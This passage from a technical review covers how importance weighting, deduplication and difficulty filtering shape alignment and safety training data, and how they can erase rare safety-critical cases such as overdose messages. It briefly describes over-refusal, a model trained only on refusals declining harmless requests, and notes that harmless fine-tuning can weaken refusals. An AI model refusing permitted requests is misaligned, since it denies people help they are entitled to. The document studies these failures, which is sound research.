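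Translation models show the same trade-off at a realistic scale. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Sampling Romanian more often, rather than giving its loss more weight, cut the variance of the gradient's size from 2.25 to 0.62, and the model learned faster. With enough training, the two methods reached the same loss on held-out text. But when the researchers paired Romanian with French and sampled Romanian very often, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. A model would be much more likely to overfit ten overdose messages repeated 50 times each than 600,000 sentences.

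### Why weighted averages match the target, and when they don't

With $p$ for the target, $q$ for the pool and $w = p/q$ as before, let $f(x)$ be any quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on example $x$. Then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,f(x) \;=\; \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

The left side of the identity is the weighted average over the pool, and the right side is the plain average over the target. A developer can therefore train for the target using only pool examples. Kimura and Hino (2024) apply the identity to training losses in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. If the weights depend only on the prompt, this application also assumes that any given prompt is answered the same way in the pool and the target.

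The cancellation requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever $p(x)$ is. If the target includes a kind of case that the pool lacks, the sum on the left omits it. Suppose such cases make up 2% of the target, and a model fails on all of them but on only 5% of the rest. The true error rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 100% = 6.9%. The weighted pool average includes only the first term, 4.9%. No choice of weights can fix this, because the pool has no examples of the missing cases to weight.

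In principle, the average weight over the pool is a warning sign, since it should be 1 and here it is 0.98. But a developer would notice this shortfall only by knowing both distributions exactly, and many methods remove it by rescaling the weights to average 1.

The identity also holds on average over all the pools a developer might have collected, and a single pool, like a small target sample, can miss a rare kind of case by chance. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the extreme example of using draws from a bell curve to study the region more than five standard deviations above its centre. Only about one draw in 3.5 million lands there, so a small sample usually contains no draws from that region to weight.

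A developer can try to correct a selector's bias afterwards by weighting each selected example by the inverse of its chance of selection, a standard method that Kimura and Hino describe. In the earlier pool of a million, one target gave each of the 500 overdose messages about a tenth of the usual chance of selection. Giving the selected messages ten times the weight of other examples would correct the imbalance on average, but most of the time none would be selected. If the selector kept only top scorers and all 500 fell below the cutoff, their chance of selection would be zero, and calculating their weights would require dividing by zero.

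### Effective sample size

Even when the pool does contain the rare kind, heavy weights make an average depend on a few examples. Statisticians gauge this with the effective sample size, a rough estimate of how many equally weighted examples would give an equally reliable average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective size equals the actual number of examples when the weights are equal, and falls to about 1 when one example has nearly all the weight. In the pool of 1,000, the weights sum to 990 × 0.5 + 10 × 50.5 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 990 × 0.25 + 10 × 2,550.25 = 25,750. The effective size is therefore 1,000²/25,750, or about 39.

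The usual remedy is clipping, which lowers any weight above a limit to that limit. Clipping at 10 leaves a total weight of 595 and raises the effective size to about 284. It also cuts the overdose messages' share of the total from 50.5% to 100/595, or 16.8%. Kimura and Hino describe two gentler adjustments. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other divides the target probability by a blend of pool and target, which prevents any weight from growing too large. Applied to the same 1,000 examples, they give:

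| Rule | Weight of an ordinary message | Weight of an overdose message | Overdose share | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 0.50 | 50.5 | 50.5% | 39 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 16.8% | 284 |
| Blend with 10% target | 0.53 | 8.5 | 14.0% | 369 |
| Square root | 0.71 | 7.1 | 9.2% | 595 |
| No weighting | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |

In this example, every change that makes training more stable also reduces the weight on the overdose messages, which need it most. A developer who tunes the weights for smooth training will move down the table and lower that weight.

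*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to work by Kong in 1992 and argues that its derivation involves too many approximations for it to be even a reasonable estimate. The formula also ignores the quantity being averaged. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes an alternative from Owen that multiplies each weight by the size of that quantity. If the model handles every ordinary message perfectly and fails equally on all the overdose messages, Owen's version gives an effective size of 10 under every rule in the table. This number is more useful here because the developer has only ten overdose messages, however heavily they are weighted. If one of the ten is mislabeled, the exact weights give that mistake 5% of the total weight.

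A high effective size is not evidence of coverage either. If the developer deleted all ten overdose messages and weighted the rest equally, the effective size would rise from 39 to 990.

### A bound on the error

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved how far the weighted loss on a sample can mislead. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the developer knows the weights exactly. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ in the class under consideration satisfies

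$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_w(h) + 2^{5/4}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}\left(\frac{k\log\frac{2en}{k} + \log\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}\right)^{3/8}$$

Here $R(h)$ is the model's true average loss on the target, $\hat R_w(h)$ is its weighted average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $k$ measures how flexible the class of models is. The true loss exceeds the weighted training loss by at most a penalty that shrinks as $n$ grows and increases with the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is $n$ divided by $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. In the overdose example, $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ is 25.75, which multiplies the penalty by about five.

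The theorem requires only that the average squared weight be finite, so individual weights can be arbitrarily large. For two bell curves of equal width with slightly different centres, the weights grow without limit in the tail, but points there are so improbable that the average squared weight stays close to 1. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) uses this example to explain why earlier results, which assumed a maximum weight, were too restrictive.

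The bound is too loose to certify a real model. With 1,000 examples, 95% confidence and the simplest class, $k = 1$, the penalty in the overdose example is about 2.4, although the loss can't exceed 1. A tighter theorem in the same paper covers a single model chosen before seeing the data. Its penalty is about 0.49 with the overdose weights, compared with 0.08 for an unweighted sample from the target. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows with the same average square, so heavy weights do make the estimate less reliable.

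In their simulations, weighting failed when the pool covered the tail too thinly. They drew training points from clusters narrower than the target's. Weighting worked when the pool's clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target's, but at 0.3 times, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 points. The pool technically still covered the whole target, but a few extreme points dominated the result.

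They also tested clipping in the easier setting. It made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are accurate than when they result from estimation error. A rare safety-critical case that is common in the target should have a large weight, so clipping that weight would be a mistake unless the estimate is poor, which may well be the case with ten examples.

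### Weights in networks that fit their data

Importance weights may also have little effect on large neural networks. In a small model, which has to make some mistakes, the weights determine which training examples it gets wrong, but a large network may be able to get every example right.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 passes through the data. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256 and repeated each run with nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of models with the same weights but different random starts.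 The 82% figure uses majority votes over the nine starts, which makes agreement more likely, but the weights still mattered very little by the end of training.

Some forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, restored part of the effect. A penalty on large parameters did so, as did batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

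When Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one class, the trained network favoured the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiments and got similar results. The effect of the weights was gone by about epoch 230. Developers therefore can't count on loss weights to compensate when a selector has removed many examples of one kind of case, even if a few remain.

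Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained why the effect fades. Let $u$ be an example's margin, meaning how strongly the network favours the right answer over the wrong one. With the usual losses, the loss on a well-learned example is close to $e^{-u}$, and multiplying it by a weight gives

$$w\,e^{-u} = e^{-(u - \log w)}$$

A weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin. An overdose message counts 101 times as much as an ordinary one, which amounts to a shift of $\log 101 \approx 4.6$. Once the network has classified everything correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, so the margins keep growing and a shift of 4.6 matters less and less. For linear models, Xu and colleagues proved that training approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes whatever the weights, which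 affect only the speed. Weights still matter when a strong penalty on large parameters or an early end to training stops the margins from growing. They also matter for data that the model can't separate, such as identical prompts with conflicting labels.

### Fine-tuning for a few passes

Developers usually fine-tune language models for far fewer epochs than these experiments used, so they will generally stop while the weights still matter. Byrd and Lipton included one language model, BERT, which they trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. In Xu and colleagues' bound for linear models, the influence of the weights also fades slowly, shrinking only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

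Importance weights may be most useful when training stops early, because an unweighted model may never learn to tell rare classes apart. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on two handwritten digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but did not separate the rare ones until step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the last distinction takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn as the first without weights, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare examples. At 1,000 to 1, that is about 32 times as long. Weighting cuts the factor to at most 1.41.

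Recent work on language models also suggests that weights change what a model learns in ordinary training. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 2B learned mathematics when fine-tuned with weights on whole examples, but struggled with weights on individual tokens. The paper's method favours examples that are already easy for the model, which might suppress unusual cases. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for setting each domain's share of the training mix. Applied to Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised the share of safety data from 4.65% to 25.25%, cut mathematics from 57.77% to 12.81%, and improved results across a range of tasks. Even with more safety data overall, a rare kind of request within it could still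 be scarce.

The weights in such work are also often mild. In a pretraining experiment on knowledge and mathematics text, the automatic rule in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) produced weights that differed by a factor of two or three. One fine-tuning method described in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) restricts its importance weights to between 0.2 and 1.8, although those weights compare two models' probabilities for a response rather than a target distribution with a data pool. None of these experiments weighted a small number of dangerous requests a hundred times more heavily than the other data.

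The number of passes is only a rough guide to when the weights' effect fades, because that depends on how well the network has fitted its data. A large language model might memorise ten overdose messages within a few passes, especially if their weights are high. The loss on them would then be close to zero, and would remain very small even when multiplied by 50.5. The weights would have almost no further effect on training, and the model's answer to an eleventh overdose message, worded differently, would depend on how well it generalises from the first ten and from everything else it has learned.

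## Removing duplicates

If eight of those ten overdose messages are light rewordings of the other two, the developer has only two distinct examples. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, reports this kind of repetition in its own test set. Its 200 harm-related queries included 66 questions on laboratory protocols, which fell into 28 groups of close copies, leaving 162 distinct queries.

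Developers routinely delete duplicates from training data. This should usually increase the share of rare cases, because common material tends to have more copies. But the developer has to decide how similar two examples must be before deleting one, and a request the model should help with can differ by a single word from one it should refuse.

### What counts as a duplicate

Exact duplicates match character for character. Near-duplicates share most of their wording, and semantic duplicates have much the same meaning even if the words differ. Each definition depends on a similarity measure. Even exact matching requires deciding whether capitals and spacing count and which parts of an example to compare. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing alignment data, compares the instruction and response together for supervised fine-tuning, and adds the chosen and rejected responses for preference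 pairs. A tool that compared only prompts would treat two examples with the same prompt and opposite answers as duplicates.

Removing copies can improve a language model. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web text dataset. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps.

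Whether two texts are redundant also depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 web texts into Chinese, French and German and measured the direction in which each version would push a model's weights. In weaker models, the directions for a text and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were much closer. A refusal translated into German might therefore teach a small model something new but be nearly a duplicate for a large one.

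### MinHash

The standard way to find near-duplicates starts by cutting each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents takes too long. *CS246*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Leskovec, 2024), estimates that at a million comparisons a second, it would take five days for a million documents and more than a year for ten million.

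MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. It puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of each text's shingles comes first. Each shingle in either text is equally likely to come first, and the two records match exactly when that shingle occurs in both texts. The probability of a match is therefore $s$. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a signature of 100 numbers.

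The next step divides the signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and flags any pair that agrees on a whole band. All $r$ numbers in one band agree with probability $s^r$, so all $b$ bands fail to match with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance of flagging the pair is

$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of 5 hashes, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 matches on a given band with probability 0.328. It matches on none of the 20 with probability 0.00035, so MinHash flags 99.96% of such pairs. It also flags 47% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.5. Other settings change these rates. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web collection, uses 14 bands of 8, while Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which takes far more computation.

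| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% | 99.5% |

A careful pipeline then checks the flagged pairs. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes one that accepts a match only if the estimated similarity is at least 0.8. Without such a check, a developer using 20 bands of 5 hashes each would treat nearly half of the pairs with a similarity of 0.5 as duplicates.

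After the check, the pipeline joins matching pairs into clusters and keeps one text from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same cluster, even when A and C are too different to match directly. Lee and colleagues found a cluster of 250,933 documents in C4. In a cluster that large, the pipeline can remove an unusual text because a chain of matches links it to a common one.

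### SemDeDup

MinHash misses paraphrases, because they share few shingles. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, compare meanings instead, in four steps:

1. A pretrained network represents each example as a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into groups, 50,000 of them in the main image experiments.
3. Within each group, the method computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Pairs above a threshold count as semantic duplicates.
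4. From each set of duplicates, the method keeps the member least similar to the centre of its group and deletes the rest.

Comparing images only within the same group cut the number of comparisons for 440 million images from about 190 million billion to under 5 trillion. However, this method misses duplicates that fall in different groups.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on LAION, a web collection of captioned images that contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and 318,000 of an icon that reads "Image not found". Deleting 37% of the data did not reduce accuracy on the ImageNet recognition benchmark, and deleting half reduced it by less than half a percentage point. Random deletion reduced accuracy much more. With 37% deleted by the method, average accuracy rose on six test sets of unusual images, such as sketches, which suggests that removing copies can help with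 uncommon cases.

The method compared only the images, so if two nearly identical images had different captions, one caption was lost. The equivalent in alignment data would be to compare only the prompts, not the responses.

Keeping the least typical member of each set gives rare cases limited protection, because all the other members are removed. Developers also change the rule to suit their purposes. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video collection built with the same approach, except that it keeps the copy with the highest resolution.

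### Two effects on rare cases

If 600,000 of the other examples in the earlier pool of a million are redundant copies, deleting them raises the share of the 500 overdose messages from 0.05% to 0.125%. A random choice of 10,000 examples would then include about 12 overdose messages instead of 5. But a threshold loose enough to merge the overdose messages as well could leave only 50 of the 500.

| Deduplication | Examples left | Overdose messages left | Expected in a random 10,000 | Chance of none |
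|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Copies of common examples | 400,000 | 500 | 12.5 | practically zero |
| Overdose messages merged too | 399,550 | 50 | 1.25 | 28% |

If the 450 deleted messages really were copies, the developer has lost little. If they differed in whether the person had already taken the pills, or was asking about a child, the developer has deleted much of what the model needed to learn. This loss doesn't depend on a target, so it can happen even if the developer later chooses a perfect one.

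Some evidence for the favourable effect comes from specialised text. *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity data, compared two training sets of 0.23 billion tokens. One was a deduplicated version of a larger set, and the other was a sample of that larger set with its duplicates left in. A Llama model trained on the deduplicated version did significantly better on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Because the two sets were the same size, removing duplicates made room for more distinct material.

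### One word that changes the answer

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from prompts that look alike but need different responses. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts made from them with small edits. For example, "kill a Python process" is a routine programming task, and its unsafe counterpart is "kill a person."

The same idea gives a pair similar to the one LIMA failed on. An owner writes, "Our dog barks all night. What can I mix into its food to keep it quiet until the morning?" A neighbour writes the same message but begins with "Their dog". The owner should get advice about vets and the causes of barking, while the neighbour's request should be refused.

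Each message has 19 words, so it has 15 five-word shingles. The changed word comes first, so it affects only one of them. The two messages share 14 of their 16 distinct shingles, which gives a similarity of 0.875, and they would count as near-duplicates at the usual threshold of 0.8. With three-character shingles, the default in CuratorKIT, the similarity of the prompts is about 0.94. If the changed word were in the middle of the message, it would affect five of the five-word shingles and the similarity would fall to 0.5. Whether the neighbour's message is kept therefore depends partly on the position of the important word.

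Suppose again that owners outnumber the neighbour a thousand to one, and that all their messages end up in one cluster. Keeping one message at random would almost certainly delete the neighbour's. SemDeDup's rule might keep the neighbour's message because it is atypical, but it would then delete every owner's message. The model would train only on the refusal, which could teach it to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). Either way, the model would no longer train on two similar messages with different answers.

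Comparing prompts and responses together largely solves the problem for MinHash. If each message had its own 150-word answer and the two answers shared no wording, the similarity of the full examples would be about 0.04. This doesn't work if a developer chooses prompts before anyone has written the answers, or if a bad dataset pairs the neighbour's message with the owner's answer.

Semantic methods can have more trouble with small edits than word-based ones. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a harmless rewording of a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while a negated version scored 0.98. A threshold of 0.97 would keep the harmless rewording and treat the negated sentence as a copy. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual notion of semantic similarity mainly reflects topic and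 leaves out negation.

A strict threshold also doesn't guarantee that matches are real. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge pairs of web documents at different levels of cosine similarity. Of the pairs at 0.99 or above, 37.5% were not true duplicates, compared with 54.5% between 0.95 and 0.96 and 85% between 0.90 and 0.92. These results are for the best of the four embedding models tested, and the same threshold was not equivalent across models.

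They then required several matches before deleting a document. Deletion takes 10 points and a match at 0.99 or above counts for 8, so no single match is enough. This lowered the error rate in the top band to 28%. The rule protects a text with only one close match, but the message about the neighbour's dog, which is close to a thousand owners' messages, would still collect enough points to be deleted. Deduplication barely changed the mix of subject areas in the collection, but a measure that broad would not detect the loss of one variant within a topic.

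Close variants seem especially useful for teaching a model when to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared two sets of harmless training examples, each used alongside refusals of harmful requests. One set had about 22,000 general-purpose examples, and the other had 248 written to resemble the harmful requests. Models trained with the 248 refused far fewer harmless prompts. A loose deduplicator that compared prompts across the harmful and harmless sets would be most likely to remove those 248.

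### When repetition is informative

In a log of real use, duplicates can also be evidence of demand. If a thousand people send nearly the same message about a medicine, deduplication makes it count the same as a message that one person sent. Deduplication also changes the shares in the denominator of the importance weights, so weights calculated on the original pool no longer apply.

Whether the copies are worth keeping depends on where they came from. The wedding sentence in C4 probably reflects automated publishing more than any interest in weddings, and repetition in synthetic data often reflects the tendencies of the model that generated it. But deleting every near-copy can remove too much, even from web data. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pretraining collection, deduplicates only within each source. It cites a report from the team behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web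 pages, that deduplicating everything together made their models worse. FineWeb2 deduplicates within each language and then repeats some documents, based partly on how many copies each originally had. This improved results even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

A developer can avoid the choice by marking duplicates instead of deleting them. *Institutional Books* (2026) does this for a library of scanned books, marking repeated paragraphs so that users can decide what to do with them. A developer who knows the size of each cluster could also give the surviving example the weight of all its copies. That would restore the cluster's share of the data but not the deleted variants.

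### Gaps between groups

The closest experimental evidence on how semantic deduplication affects less common cases comes from images of people. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on three versions of a LAION collection with about 375 million usable image-text pairs. The first version was complete. They removed half of the second with SemDeDup, and half of the third with a different rule for which duplicate to keep.

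FairDeDup chooses which duplicates to keep using written descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. As it works through a cluster, it tracks the description that the images kept so far match least well. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches that description.

Slyman and colleagues then tested how well each model recognised people in 52 occupations and similar roles. For each role, they compared the share of people the model identified correctly in two groups. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

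| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, top five guesses | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Gender gap, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender gap, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin-tone gap, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin-tone gap, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

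SemDeDup lowered general accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the largest gender gap grew by more than four points, so a developer who checked only the general benchmark would have missed the wider gap. The results for skin tone and age were mixed, and FairDeDup widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. Each version of the data had only one model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

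The researchers also deduplicated a labelled image set ten times to see which people were removed. The share of images showing people outside the majority gender category fell from 32.92% to 31.91% with SemDeDup and to 32.29% with FairDeDup, a statistically significant difference between the two methods. This shows that the rule for choosing which images to keep can change who is left without any loss on standard benchmarks, provided somebody has named the groups in advance. But these are small shifts in large groups, and they don't show what would happen to a kind of example that makes up 0.05% of a pool.

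### Deduplication in alignment data

Recent work on instruction and safety data mostly reports that deduplication does not harm general performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, describes removing instruction examples whose prompts and responses had very similar embeddings. Dropping the most similar 10 to 20% did not harm the models' core capabilities, but this result is reassuring only about ordinary tasks.

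*SEA-Guard* (2026), which trains safety classifiers for Southeast Asian languages, reduces redundancy with a simple classifier that uses an example's individual words to predict whether it is safe. It then prunes the examples whose labels those words make obvious. A harmless prompt that contains the word "kill" should tend to be kept, because the word suggests the wrong label. This pruning may therefore preserve more of XSTest's pairs than a similarity threshold would.

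As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the safety-critical cases that deduplication removes from alignment data, or compared how models handle those cases when trained on data with and without deduplication. An inexpensive first test would be to run a deduplicator on XSTest's paired prompts at several thresholds and count how many pairs it merges. MinHash would probably leave most pairs unmerged, because each prompt is a single short sentence and changing one word affects a large part of it. An embedding model could merge many more. Longer prompts would be a harder test for both methods.

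## Telling a rare case from a bad example

Deduplication removes examples that are too similar to others. Many selectors instead remove examples that are far from the rest of the data or that a model predicts badly. Many of these examples are mistakes, so the argument against removing them depends on whether others are correct and matter for safety.

### Four reasons for a high loss

A selector that removes high-loss or distant examples will catch at least four kinds of preference pair.

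| Kind | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rare case | A user asks how to clean a carpet stain and mentions having just swallowed a bottle of pills. The label favours the reply that urges emergency help. | Keep it and look for more |
| Label error | A user asks for a senator's home address. The label marks the refusal as the worse reply. | Correct or remove it |
| Too hard for the model | Two first-aid answers differ only in a child's dose, which depends on a calculation the model can't do. | Leave it out for this model |
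| Disagreement | A self-described security expert asks for code that finds software flaws. Annotators split between providing it and first asking about authorisation. | Keep it with every annotator's vote |

A pair can belong to more than one row. For example, a message about an overdose in a language the model handles poorly is both rare and too hard.

The DPO loss shows why one score can't separate a rare case from a bad example. The loss starts at about 0.69 for every pair. It falls if the other training pairs teach the model to prefer the chosen response, for instance to 0.31 when $\beta m = 1$. It stays near 0.69 if they have no bearing on the pair, and rises if they teach the opposite preference, reaching 1.31 when $\beta m = -1$. Ordinary pairs about carpet stains favour thorough cleaning advice, so they could raise the loss on the pair with the pills. A wrong label has the same effect,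 because the rest of the data also favours the other response in that case.

### Discarding the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that developers should drop the hardest preference pairs even when the labels are right. Their method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves and train a model on each with ordinary DPO.
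2. Use each model to compute the loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, which gives six models and three scores for every pair, and average the scores.
4. Sort the pairs by average loss, keep the easiest half, and train the final model on them from easiest to hardest.

Scoring held-out pairs keeps a pair from looking easy just because the model memorised it. Gao and colleagues also recorded the training step at which models began to reliably distinguish the two responses in a pair. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs, and the held-out loss correlated with that order at about 0.93. Difficulty therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a pair.

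They trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of general preference data, and measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO | Ordinary DPO, adjusted for length | Selective DPO, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

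The raw gains are 16.4 and 9.8 percentage points. Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers, which judges often favour, and adjusting for length reduces the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points. The researchers also chose to keep half the data after comparing models on the same benchmark's prompts, though with a different judge, so the results may slightly overstate the gains. Even so, the gains are large. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

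Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. On a smaller dataset, the best share to keep was about 64% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion, and 81% for one with 14 billion. So the largest model could use about half of the pairs the smallest had to leave out. If a developer filters a dataset with a small model and reuses the result for a large one, the large model loses pairs it could have learned from. Gao and colleagues tested a mild version of this by training the 7-billion model with the 3-billion model's ranking. The 7-billion model did slightly worse than it did with its own ranking.

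One experiment swapped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs to test whether they were simply mislabelled. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem. But a large minority of the original labels could still have been wrong. If 30% were, swapping every label would leave 70% wrong.

The samples that Gao and colleagues printed suggest that the harder pairs include both correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. Pairs near the 60% mark had correct labels but required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues judged two of the three hardest pairs to be mislabelled. In one, the user asks only for punctuation, but the preferred reply adds an essay about a ferry route.

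### What Selective DPO leaves out

Dropping the hard pairs lowered mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter excluding mathematical pairs, which tend to be hard, and to the model often giving correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

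This supports half of the second premise. A filter that made a model much better at general conversation also removed correct examples of a recognisable kind. The researchers could see the damage because a standard mathematics benchmark exists.

They did not test whether the same thing happens to rare safety cases. Their evaluation used three conversation benchmarks and six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, none of which measures how a model handles a harmful request or an emergency. Their analysis of the hard pairs covers response length, reward scores and a few samples, but not safety topics.

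If a dataset has only six pairs of some kind, each scoring model trains on about three of them, which may be too few to learn from. The loss on the held-out pairs would then stay near 0.69 or go higher, and all six could land in the discarded half. But a blunt request for a weapon is easy to score correctly even if the weapon is obscure, because the refusal resembles thousands of others. Pairs like the one about the carpet, in which the right response breaks a common pattern, are most at risk.

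A filter can also be right about nearly everything it removes and still lose the rare cases. Suppose the 500 hardest pairs in a pool of 10,000 consist of 480 with wrong labels and the pool's only 20 pairs about overdoses, all labeled correctly. A selector that drops the hardest 5% is right about 96% of the pairs it removes, but it removes every overdose pair.

### Wrong labels and misread labels

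Developers have good reason to distrust the labels in public safety data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) audited two widely used preference datasets by having GPT-4o-mini classify every response as safe or unsafe under a written policy. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the "chosen" responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. It classified 87.2% of the "rejected" responses in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, as safe.

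It sounds as if most of the labels are backwards, but the figures mainly reflect what the labels mean. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks the safer of two responses, and both may be harmful. In HH-RLHF, according to Kumar and colleagues, "rejected" marks the less helpful response, which may be perfectly safe. Their published percentages are enough to work out the full breakdown:

| Type of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
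|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row is backwards for safety. The judge isn't accurate enough to measure such small shares well. In a separate check on 200 responses, it disagreed with human annotators 7% of the time, nearly always by labeling an unsafe response safe.

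Some of the labels are plainly harmful to train on. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply to the request for a senator's home address is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. A developer training a model for safety should remove that pair or swap its labels.

Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs in the first row, which came to 10,931 out of 92,840, or 11.8%. This makes sense for teaching a model to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, but it also discards many pairs whose labels are correct in their original sense, some of which could matter for safety. Suppose both replies to the user who swallowed the pills are harmless, but only one says to call for help. The judge, whose policy covers dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment, would probably rate both replies safe, and the filter would then drop the pair.

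### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

A developer may also want to drop an example whose label and content are both fine. Fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary, harmless instruction data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to identify the examples responsible so that developers can filter them out.

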